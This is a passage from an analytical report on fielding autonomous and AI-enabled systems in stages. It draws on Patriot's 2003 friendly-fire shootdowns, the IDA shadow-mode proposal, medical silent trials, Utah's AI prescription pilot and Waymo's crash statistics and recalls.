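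The aircraft had also changed by the time of the decision. New F-35s were being built with an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3, which includes a new main computer. The upgrade's software was still unstable months after the operational tests had ended, and some test pilots had to restart their radar and electronic warfare systems in flight. The Pentagon refused to accept these aircraft, so Lockheed Martin parked them at its plants. Because the refusal stopped deliveries, it was a more effective gate than the full-rate decision.

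### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with interceptor missiles. Unlike the F-35, it was an established weapon when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. It had been used in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2003 the coalition deployed about 60 fire units, the batteries that track targets and launch interceptors.

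The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot units also fired on two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile homing in on its radar and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it, causing no casualties.

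The board found three main shortfalls. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people might not react in time, but it was poorly suited to Iraq, where coalition aircraft made about 41,000 individual flights over 30 days while the Iraqis fired nine missiles that needed intercepting.

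Patriot attacked two friendly aircraft for every nine enemy missiles. Its error rate still seems low, because those two aircraft were among 41,000 sorties, or one in every 20,500. If Patriot had faced ten times as many missiles and a tenth as many friendly flights, with the same error rate, it would have engaged 90 missiles and, on average, 0.2 friendly aircraft. The same machine with the same crews would have looked safe rather than dangerous because there were fewer friendly flights for each enemy missile.

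Patriot's earlier combat experience had not included the mixture of targets it faced in Iraq in 2003. In 1991 it had become known for engaging Scud ballistic missiles, and the Army prepared for the next war accordingly. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". The 1991 record was thus a poor guide to the danger in 2003, and the training that followed may have made that danger worse.

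Range tests were also too small to reliably reveal wrongful engagements of friendly aircraft. A missile range can present a battery with a few targets, but coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,400 sorties a day over and around Iraq. Even in 2005, testers evaluating a whole Patriot battalion relied on simulators to present realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. At the error rate seen in Iraq, an exercise with 1,000 friendly sorties would have had only about a 5% chance of producing even one wrongful engagement.

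The underlying fault was much easier to see than the shootings it helped cause. The board noted that the identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a thorough repair. The peacetime stage had revealed the problem, but nobody with the power to act on it had done enough. This case fits well with Koopman's emphasis on warning signs.

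Limiting the weapon's functions, an approach developed in a 2020 Institute for Defense Analyses proposal, would not have been enough on its own to prevent Patriot's two fatal errors. Patriot's job in Iraq was only to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against missiles aimed at its radars, and both errors came from misidentifying an aircraft as one of these permitted targets. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, repairing the identification system, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. But human control takes time, and the board expected future wars to bring simultaneous missile and air attacks, which would leave crews even less time to check each target.

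Patriot illustrates a problem with every stage of fielding a weapon in peacetime. The formulas for learning from past operation assume that the operational profile stays the same, but war changes it abruptly. Allies who have never trained together share the airspace, communications fail, and the enemy looks for weaknesses that the tests missed. Years of peacetime flying can give a military good evidence about a new aircraft's engines and maintenance, which work much the same way in war, but far less evidence about whether the aircraft will correctly identify a target. The F-35's testers needed their simulator for this reason, although a simulator covers only the situations its designers thought to include. Even an earlier war is an imperfect sample of the next one, as Patriot's use in 1991 and 2003 showed.

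### Rules for weapons that use AI

Software that learns from data makes this problem harder because its behaviour is difficult to predict outside the conditions it was trained on. In the preface to *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre argued that the military could draw on its decades of experience with automation as it adopted more autonomous systems.

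Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Most need approval from a group of senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later differ substantially from those approved. The directive also calls for retesting after changes to the system, including those that result from machine learning.

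It is still unclear whether these rules would apply to a case like Patriot's. Someone would have had to recognise before the invasion that airspace with thousands of friendly flights was a substantially different environment. The directive also exempts some supervised systems that protect occupied sites from sudden or overwhelming attack, and Patriot's automatic mode resembles these.

In February 2025 the Pentagon published a guidebook on the developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. It recommends testing throughout a system's life, because a model that performed well on its test data may perform worse as conditions diverge from that data. This is sensible advice for staged fielding, but a guidebook cannot delay a programme as the law on operational testing can.

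### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in late 2026

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics and Anduril have been developing competing designs under prototype contracts since April 2024. The Air Force began limited fielding before any production contract, giving early aircraft to an Experimental Operations Unit to work out how to use them. Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* reports that in April 2026 the unit finished an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California, flying several sorties to practise operating and supplying the drones under threat of attack.

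The production decision followed on 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. General Atomics and Anduril both won contracts, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports a first order of at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Stassis (2026), in *Vengeance and Fury*, reported that in September the Air Force named the General Atomics aircraft Vengeance and the Anduril aircraft Fury. That month the Air Force also announced a new production goal, which Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, put at more than three times the first order.

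The June contracts cover both the final phase of development and production, repeating on a smaller scale the overlap that caused problems for the F-35. The overlap may be more acceptable here because a drone crash does not kill a pilot, and 150 aircraft are far fewer than 990. Weapons testing was still under way at the end of the year. On 2 December, Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that the General Atomics drone had fired an air-to-air missile from inside its fuselage in an Air Force test. A successful launch shows that the missile can leave the aircraft safely, but it does not test whether the drone can tell friend from enemy in crowded airspace.

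That evidence depends mostly on the software, which the Air Force had not finished choosing when it ordered the aircraft. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts* describes a continuing competition for the software that will control them, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) names Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace as the contenders to be the main supplier. Because the software is separate, the Air Force can replace a poor program without scrapping the aircraft, but flight hours under one company's software are weak evidence of how another's will perform.

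The functions the drones may perform matter as much as their number. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls them semi-autonomous. Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human operator has selected. If the CCA stay within that definition, the Air Force can field them without senior review. A later update that let them select their own targets would require that review, even if the aircraft looked the same from the outside.

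Low-rate production limits how many aircraft exist, but not how many receive new software at once. The Air Force could spend years building its first 150 drones and then install an update on all of them within days. To field the autonomy software in stages, as it does the aircraft, it would have to try each substantial update on a few drones and approve it separately before installing it on the rest.

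## Approving one low-risk function at a time: the IDA proposal of 2020

An armed force can limit which functions a new system uses, as well as how many systems it fields. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to do this in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US nonprofit that runs three federally funded research centres. They call it Graded Autonomy with Limited Capability Fielding. The system enters service with all its functions complete, but it may use only the least risky one that is useful. While it does that job, it records what it would have done with the others.

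The method suits machines that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. For example, a robot that replaced a neurosurgeon would have to diagnose patients, plan operations and carry them out, and a mistake at any step could kill. Brains differ in structure and blood vessels, the same disease can look different in two patients, and a simulator that is slightly wrong about tissue mechanics could make a fatal cut look harmless. Simulators also mislead in simpler settings. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared driving software in simulation and on a physical vehicle. In one set of runs, the vehicle failed four times out of eight, while the simulation showed no failures because it masked the software's perception errors.

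### From reconnaissance to attack

Hospitals already face this problem with human surgeons, and Porter and colleagues borrow their solution. A new resident does low-risk work while an experienced doctor watches, ready to step in. The resident may not yet do riskier work, but the supervisor can ask how the resident would handle it for the current patient. If the work and the answers are good, the resident gets more freedom on low-risk tasks and starts riskier ones under supervision.

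For an autonomous fighter aircraft, the developer first builds and trains every function, including attack. Testers then formally test and certify only its reconnaissance function, which might be enough for a service to declare initial operational capability (IOC). During real missions and exercises, the aircraft also runs electronic attack in "shadow mode", working out when and how it would have attacked enemy equipment and storing each decision without acting on it. Evaluators judge these decisions much as a supervisor judges a medical resident's answers. If they are satisfied, they approve electronic attack, but at first a human must authorise each engagement. At later approval stages, they can relax the supervision, allow a riskier task, or both.

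Armed forces more often add functions as engineers finish them, so an aircraft fielded for reconnaissance has no attack software to run in shadow mode during its flights. In the IDA method, the software for the next function is already finished and awaits only approval. Approving it need not change the software, so the shadow records can come from the same version that will later act. The disadvantage is that the buyer pays for the whole aircraft before anyone knows whether its riskier functions will be approved, and a fleet of half-used aircraft creates pressure to approve them.

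The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends something close to approval by function. Under "task-based certification", testers certify a system for particular tasks and add more as it matures, as they do with human operators in training. They withhold certification for tasks where the system has not proved trustworthy enough. The guidebook warns that realistic scenarios take time and money to prepare, and that judging complex decisions is partly subjective.

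### What the method requires

The aircraft must record its own decisions because human observers cannot record them in enough detail. An observer might describe two situations as "a truck on a road in light rain" even though the sensor readings differ and the software treats them differently. Porter and colleagues want the system to log its inputs, its outputs and preferably the steps between, and to send the logs securely to evaluators. An enemy with access to the logs might use them to partly reverse-engineer the weapon, or alter them to corrupt its training or evaluation.

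Evaluators also have to understand why the system made its decisions. Suppose American F-35s play the enemy in an exercise and the autonomous fighter's shadow records contain no attack on them. The fighter may have failed to detect a threat or correctly identified the aircraft as friendly. Porter and colleagues therefore favour software divided into modules that pass readable results to one another, so that evaluators can see how the fighter identified other aircraft before it decided what to do. The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends recording these internal steps, but acknowledges that tools for doing so are lacking and that the recordings may still not make an AI component understandable.

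The method is limited to tasks that a person can meaningfully oversee, because supervisors must have time to intervene. Patriot crews facing a missile attack often could not provide that oversight. A simple safety program can partly substitute for a supervisor by taking control if, for example, the aircraft leaves its permitted area. The guidebook recommends such programs, but describes defining the boundary of safe behaviour and checking it in real time as a significant challenge.

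When the software changes, testers may have to retest functions they have already approved, because a change in one module may affect everything downstream. Porter and colleagues admit they see no clear way to do this thoroughly, cheaply and quickly. Developers will want to train the software on the mistakes in its shadow records, but those records cannot then serve as an independent test of the new version. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) calls for test data that have nothing in common with the training data and that developers never see. It also requires operational testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue once the system is in use. But the manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI.

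### What shadow mode can measure

Shadow mode works best when the right answer does not depend on what the system does. A friendly aircraft, for example, is friendly whether or not a Patriot battery fires at it. At the error rate seen in Iraq in 2003, a Patriot network in shadow mode would have logged two misclassifications over 41,000 friendly flights instead of shooting down two aircraft. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that level takes about 61,500 correct classifications in a row, by the rule of three. Shadow mode could collect them without endangering anyone, so for such tasks it removes much of the conflict between gathering exposure and limiting harm.

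Shadow testing still samples only the situations that the approved function encounters. If one reconnaissance flight in 100 encounters a target worth attacking, 10,000 flights produce only 100 shadow decisions about whether to attack. Even if all 100 are correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

Most published evaluations come from medicine, where researchers usually call them silent trials or silent deployments. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model had scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means it always ranks a sick infant above a healthy one and 0.5 is no better than chance. In a silent trial on new patients, whose care did not depend on its output, it scored 0.50. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had shifted. After they corrected for this, the model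 scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

Results since then have been less dramatic. *From prediction to practice* (2026) reports on a model that predicts which patients will miss MRI appointments. Over 13 months and 5,882 appointments, the model scored 0.61 on the same scale, down from 0.65 in earlier validation, partly because the mix of appointments had changed. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes six months of silent predictions for 1,052 heart admissions at a London children's hospital. Clinicians could not see the predictions, so the predictions could not influence the outcomes used to score them.

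Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 older notes, it scored 0.92 out of 1 for detecting current side effects, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In three months of silent deployment on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. Some of the drop is due to a harder measure, because the later scores also covered each side effect's severity and cause, and the doctor's certainty about the cause. The researchers attribute the decline to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of cases.

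Shadow mode can also help an operator choose settings before going live. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial system in shadow mode at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. It analysed 13,802 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested over two months in 2024. The team wanted to know which of the 124 abnormalities it detects should move a scan up the queue:

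| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Share of known cancers flagged | Share of all referred scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 with the strongest link to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 chosen with clinicians' advice | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All 41 of clinical significance | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The main result of shadow mode is the last column, which shows the workload that each setting would create. The evidence on cancer is weaker. The middle column comes from a separate set of 1,282 older scans on which radiologists had already reported an abnormality, so it cannot show whether the system would find cancers that they miss. In the shadow-mode group, the team did not check who had cancer and assumed that 1% did. On that assumption, they estimate that 99.95% of the patients left unflagged at the chosen setting would be free of detectable cancer, compared with 99% of all the patients. Employees of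 the system's maker and of the company whose platform ran it were among the authors.

### What shadow mode cannot measure

A shadow record shows what a system chose, but not what would have happened if people had acted on that choice. In Manchester, it could not show whether radiologists would read flagged scans sooner, or what would happen to patients whose unflagged scans then waited longer. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, conclude that silent deployment can establish how well a model performs locally, but not whether acting on its output improves outcomes. Measuring that effect requires comparing people who use the system with people who do not, ideally with random assignment. Gallifant and colleagues ran such a comparison with 17 research staff and 20 notes. The system cut the median time per note from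 428 to 242 seconds and raised the share of completely correct answers, but did not significantly improve the overall accuracy of severity grades.

The problem is worse where other people react within seconds. Suppose a shadow program would have braked and the human driver did not. The log records what happened without braking, but engineers cannot tell from it whether the car behind would have stopped in time. Salako and Muhammad describe the reverse case, in which a safety monitor does brake and the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers can simulate what would have happened, including the likely responses of other road users, but the answer then depends on the simulator. This is a difficulty for the IDA proposal, which is intended for systems that nobody can simulate credibly.

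Shadow decisions also start from situations that the approved function created. A reconnaissance aircraft tries to avoid enemy defences, whereas an attacking aircraft provokes them and must then decide how to respond. A thousand reconnaissance flights could therefore record only the first decision in each attack and none of the later ones. At some point the unapproved function has to act, with few units and close supervision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which recommends shadow mode for safety-critical control software, accordingly places a small live trial between shadow mode and full deployment.

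Published uses in driving are more limited than the IDA proposal. Porter and colleagues noted in 2020 that Tesla was doing something partly similar, which it called shadow testing. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), researchers let a trained program drive a real car at up to 15 kilometres per hour while the components that had scored its behaviour during training ran in shadow mode. This helped them check whether the software's estimates of risk matched the car's behaviour. The trial did not test a riskier driving function awaiting approval.

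### Supervision, and the next function

Utah is piloting an AI system under graded supervision. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes how the system, from the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. State officials forbid it to handle controlled drugs, change treatments or start new prescriptions, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. According to Healthesystems, a physician checks each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards.

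Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when the pilot was still in its first phase. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommendations and agreed with 91% of them, and the state has begun an independent review. Utah's medical licensing board had asked for the programme to be suspended, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That review protects current patients but does not show whether the system is ready for less supervision.

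The first gate is small for this purpose, since 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is about 1.3 per drug. Even if none of the 250 renewals had a serious error, the rule of three would exclude only error rates above 1.2%, or 240 errors among 20,000 patients. Fortune (2026) describes a stricter rule that requires 250 reviewed renewals for each category of medication.

Supervision can also make a system look safer than it is. If an AI proposes a harmful renewal once in 100 cases and doctors catch nine out of ten, a harmful renewal reaches a patient once in 1,000 cases. Without the doctors, that rate would be ten times higher. Evaluators should therefore count the doctors' corrections as well as the injuries. Corrections are informative only if the doctors are paying attention, however. Poursoltan and colleagues note that when reviewers change little, the AI may be accurate or the reviewers may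 be relying on it too much. They recommend that someone adjudicate each disagreement, because the human is sometimes wrong. In one study of hospital records that they cite, human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements. Adjudication misses any error that the reviewer accepts. To find those errors, some reviewers would have to decide cases before seeing the AI's answer, as in a silent trial.

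Doctronic's founders told Fortune that, if the system proves safe, they hope to extend it to new low-risk prescriptions such as antibiotics. Unlike a renewal, which continues a treatment a doctor has already chosen, a new prescription requires a diagnosis. A good record on renewals may be useful evidence of how well the system handles tasks common to both, such as checking for drug interactions, but it is almost no evidence of whether the system can tell a bacterial infection from a viral one. Under the IDA method, the system would first record which antibiotic, if any, it would prescribe, while doctors treated the same patients without seeing its choice. Evaluators could then compare its choices with the doctors', but they could not learn from the records how a patient would have fared on a drug the doctor did not prescribe.

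## Waymo's expansion from a few cars to several thousand

California licenses driverless cars in steps that resemble the IDA proposal. A company starts with a person in the car who can take over, then gets permission to remove that person, and needs further approval for each new area. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has passed through every step. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. That is enough driving to show what a staged expansion can and cannot establish.

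### Permits from two agencies

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit. The first lets a company test its cars with a trained driver at the wheel, the second lets it test them without one, and the third, a deployment permit, lets it offer them to the public. According to the California State Assembly (2026), the DMV first allowed driverless testing and deployment on 2 April 2018. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers.

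Removing the safety driver changes the evidence available to evaluators. During testing with a safety driver, companies report their mileage and the times the driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) gives the total mileage for the year to November 2025. The takeovers, like the physicians' corrections in Utah's prescription pilot, reveal mistakes that a supervisor kept from doing harm. Once there is no driver in the car, evaluators have to rely on crashes, traffic citations, complaints and whatever the company finds in its own logs.

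A deployment permit also sets an operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and other conditions in which the cars may operate. On 21 November 2025, the DMV extended Waymo's domain to more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and approved a new vehicle called the Ojai. Waymo then had to ask the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area. CPUC staff answered the request on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval (CPUC, 2026).

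### Places, roads and cars

Waymo received California's first driverless testing permit in October 2018. Hawkins (2018) reported that the company would limit those cars to Mountain View and four other communities around its headquarters, and would notify any new community and get the DMV's permission before expanding. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

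Waymo carried passengers only on ordinary streets in all these cities until 12 November 2025, when it began offering freeway trips around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The first freeway trips went to riders who had opted in to new features (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). The next year, the company had 13 operating areas and allowed freeway driving in five of them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

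Recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, are the best public measure of the fleet's size, because Waymo must report how many vehicles a fault affects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 vehicles with driverless software from before November 2024, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 3,067 with software from autumn 2025. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a May 2026 recall of 3,791 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 3,871, and covers only cars capable of driverless freeway operation. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives a figure of 4,488 for two recalls in November 2026.

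Press counts of Waymo's vehicles can mislead about growth. CBT News' *Waymo faces NHTSA probe after passing stopped school bus* reports that NHTSA's first school-bus investigation, in October 2025, covered 2,000 vehicles, but Waymo's own filing two months later listed 3,067 with the same fault. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November 2026 recalls covered 3,871 vehicles. That figure may be out of date, because it is the same as the number in the freeway recall Waymo filed in July.

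Mileage has grown even faster than the fleet. Waymo (2026) reported 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, so its cars drove almost a fifth of their lifetime total in the following three months. At the company's rate of four million miles a week, even a confidence horizon equal to all the miles its cars have driven would last only about 16 months.

### The crash record on city streets

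Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers in five cities. Through June 2026 its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 82% fewer with any reported injury.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
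|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on how the company builds the human benchmark. Its researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road in Waymo's comparison, which excludes freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose miles are both in the total. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more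 crashes. For injury crashes, they also raise the human rate, based on a federal estimate that people don't report 32% of such crashes to the police.

That last correction is hard to verify for any one city, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury comparison uses no such correction.

The 95% figure is based on only about three crashes involving Waymo's cars. Waymo equates the reduction to 55 fewer crashes, which implies a benchmark of about 58. If the expected number for Waymo's cars were 7.8, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Even 7.8 is 87% below the benchmark, so chance alone cannot plausibly explain the difference. Missing records also add doubt, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot obtain the police report in time. If three such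 crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be about 90%.

Human drivers in the benchmark include drunk drivers and people in old cars. The comparison is therefore with present traffic, which is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo with people driving recent models. It found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than those in recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the official mileage data are annual averages.

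The comparison includes every crash regardless of fault. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. The statistics can include this as one injury crash, but they cannot show whether a careful driver would have approached the school more slowly.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the method, with results for 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 12 serious crashes over that distance and 58 over the distance Waymo has now covered. The newer data therefore allow a much more reliable estimate for severe injuries. Waymo still does the analysis itself, though it uses crash reports that NHTSA requires and publishes the files needed to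 repeat the calculation. In a comment Waymo published with its March figures, Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the transportation institute UMTRI, said that the consistency across cities strengthened the conclusions.

The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that the expansion was exposing unusual situations faster than the software could handle them, and that a service unable to recognise cones and closure signs reliably was not ready for highways. Good crash statistics do not answer this criticism, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the record and no crashes. The crash comparison also pools every software version since the service began, because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. It can therefore show that the programme as a whole has reduced crashes on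 city streets but miss a new fault in the latest version.

### What the mileage supports about deaths

Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. But its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most about three of the crashes it has classified can have been fatal. The conclusions its mileage can support depend on exactly how many were.

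If there had been none, the rule of three would apply. Once a fatal crash has occurred, the calculation needs the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of rare, independent events. When the expected number is m, the chance of seeing no events is e⁻ᵐ, and the chance of seeing at most one is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m). The 95% upper limit is the m that makes so low a count only 5% likely. It is 3.0 for no events and 4.7 for one, and dividing it by 271 million miles gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

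| Fatal crashes observed | Upper limit on expected number | Upper limit per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to bring the limit down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.7 | About 430 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.3 | About 580 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.9 | About 710 million |

The last column uses the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles from Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo's highest plausible rate would be about the same as the human rate. With one fatal crash, the best estimate of Waymo's rate would be about a third of the human rate, but a rate 1.6 times the human rate would still be plausible. With three, the best estimate would be about equal to the human rate. The mileage alone therefore does not establish that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

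This benchmark is probably slightly unfair to Waymo. It counts deaths nationwide, whereas Waymo's method would count both vehicles in a fatal two-car collision and so produce a higher human rate. A proper comparison would use the rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes on the same streets.

The fleet is now large enough that, at four million miles a week, its total would rise from 271 million miles to the target of 430 million in under ten months, although each further fatal crash would add roughly another 140 million miles to the target.

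Waymo has also studied deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and because the study covers only crashes that human drivers had, it cannot reveal a fatal mistake that only software would make.

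### School buses, and evidence for a fix

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. In its December recall filing, the company traced this to a software release dated 20 August. Earlier versions had a feature that kept the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and needing to move out of the way.

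Waymo did not deploy the release broadly until mid-September, almost a month after its date. The first known incident came on 22 September, and the company later linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault. Across a fleet of 3,067 cars, that is about one citation per 13,000 car-days. At that rate, a two-week trial on 100 cars would have had about a 10% chance of producing a citation. Citations miss many incidents, so a company that examined every encounter with a school bus could have had a better chance of finding the fault, but it would have needed to know beforehand to check those encounters.

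The fault caused no collisions, so it would not have appeared in the crash statistics however long the cars drove. In September, an Atlanta television station aired video of one car driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA began its investigation the next month. The Austin school district documented 19 illegal passings, according to Michigan Public (2025). The station and the school district provided some of the evidence that a safety driver would have provided at an earlier stage.

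Waymo decided on 30 October to release a software fix ahead of its normal schedule, and installed it on successive groups of cars from 5 to 17 November. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. In American law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal admission of a safety defect, together with a remedy, and doesn't always require owners to return the car. Waymo owns its fleet and can update it remotely, so every car had the new software before the company filed the recall on 10 December. For a robotaxi, a recall mainly serves to put the fault, its cause and the number of cars affected on public record, which helps the regulator check later whether the remedy worked.

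Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, reported that Waymo believed its November updates had "meaningfully improved performance". Citations had been coming about once every four days, so 13 days without one would have suggested some improvement, since by the rule of three such a gap was unlikely if the updates had done nothing. Showing that they had removed 90% of the problem would have taken ten times as long, or about four months of school days like those before the updates.

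Contrary evidence arrived much sooner. Austin officials pointed to at least three times that Waymo vehicles passed school buses after 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025). The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, began examining incidents in the city, including two in mid-January. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction.

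That majority shows that the problem continued after the correction, but not that the correction was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months. The period since then is much longer and the fleet has grown, so a lower rate could still produce more incidents. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires somebody to see the car and report it. The number of passings per encounter with a stopped bus would be much better evidence, and the cars' sensor logs are the natural place to find it.

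### Freeways as a separate stage

Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles on city streets when it opened freeways to the public, but those miles gave little evidence about how its cars would handle freeway construction zones. On a freeway, the cars approach closures at high speed, and a ramp or a line of cones may be the only sign that a familiar lane is shut. Waymo treated freeways as a new stage in that it limited the first riders and cities, which reduced the number of trips but did not make any single trip easier.

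Problems appeared after five months. According to Waymo's July recall report, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

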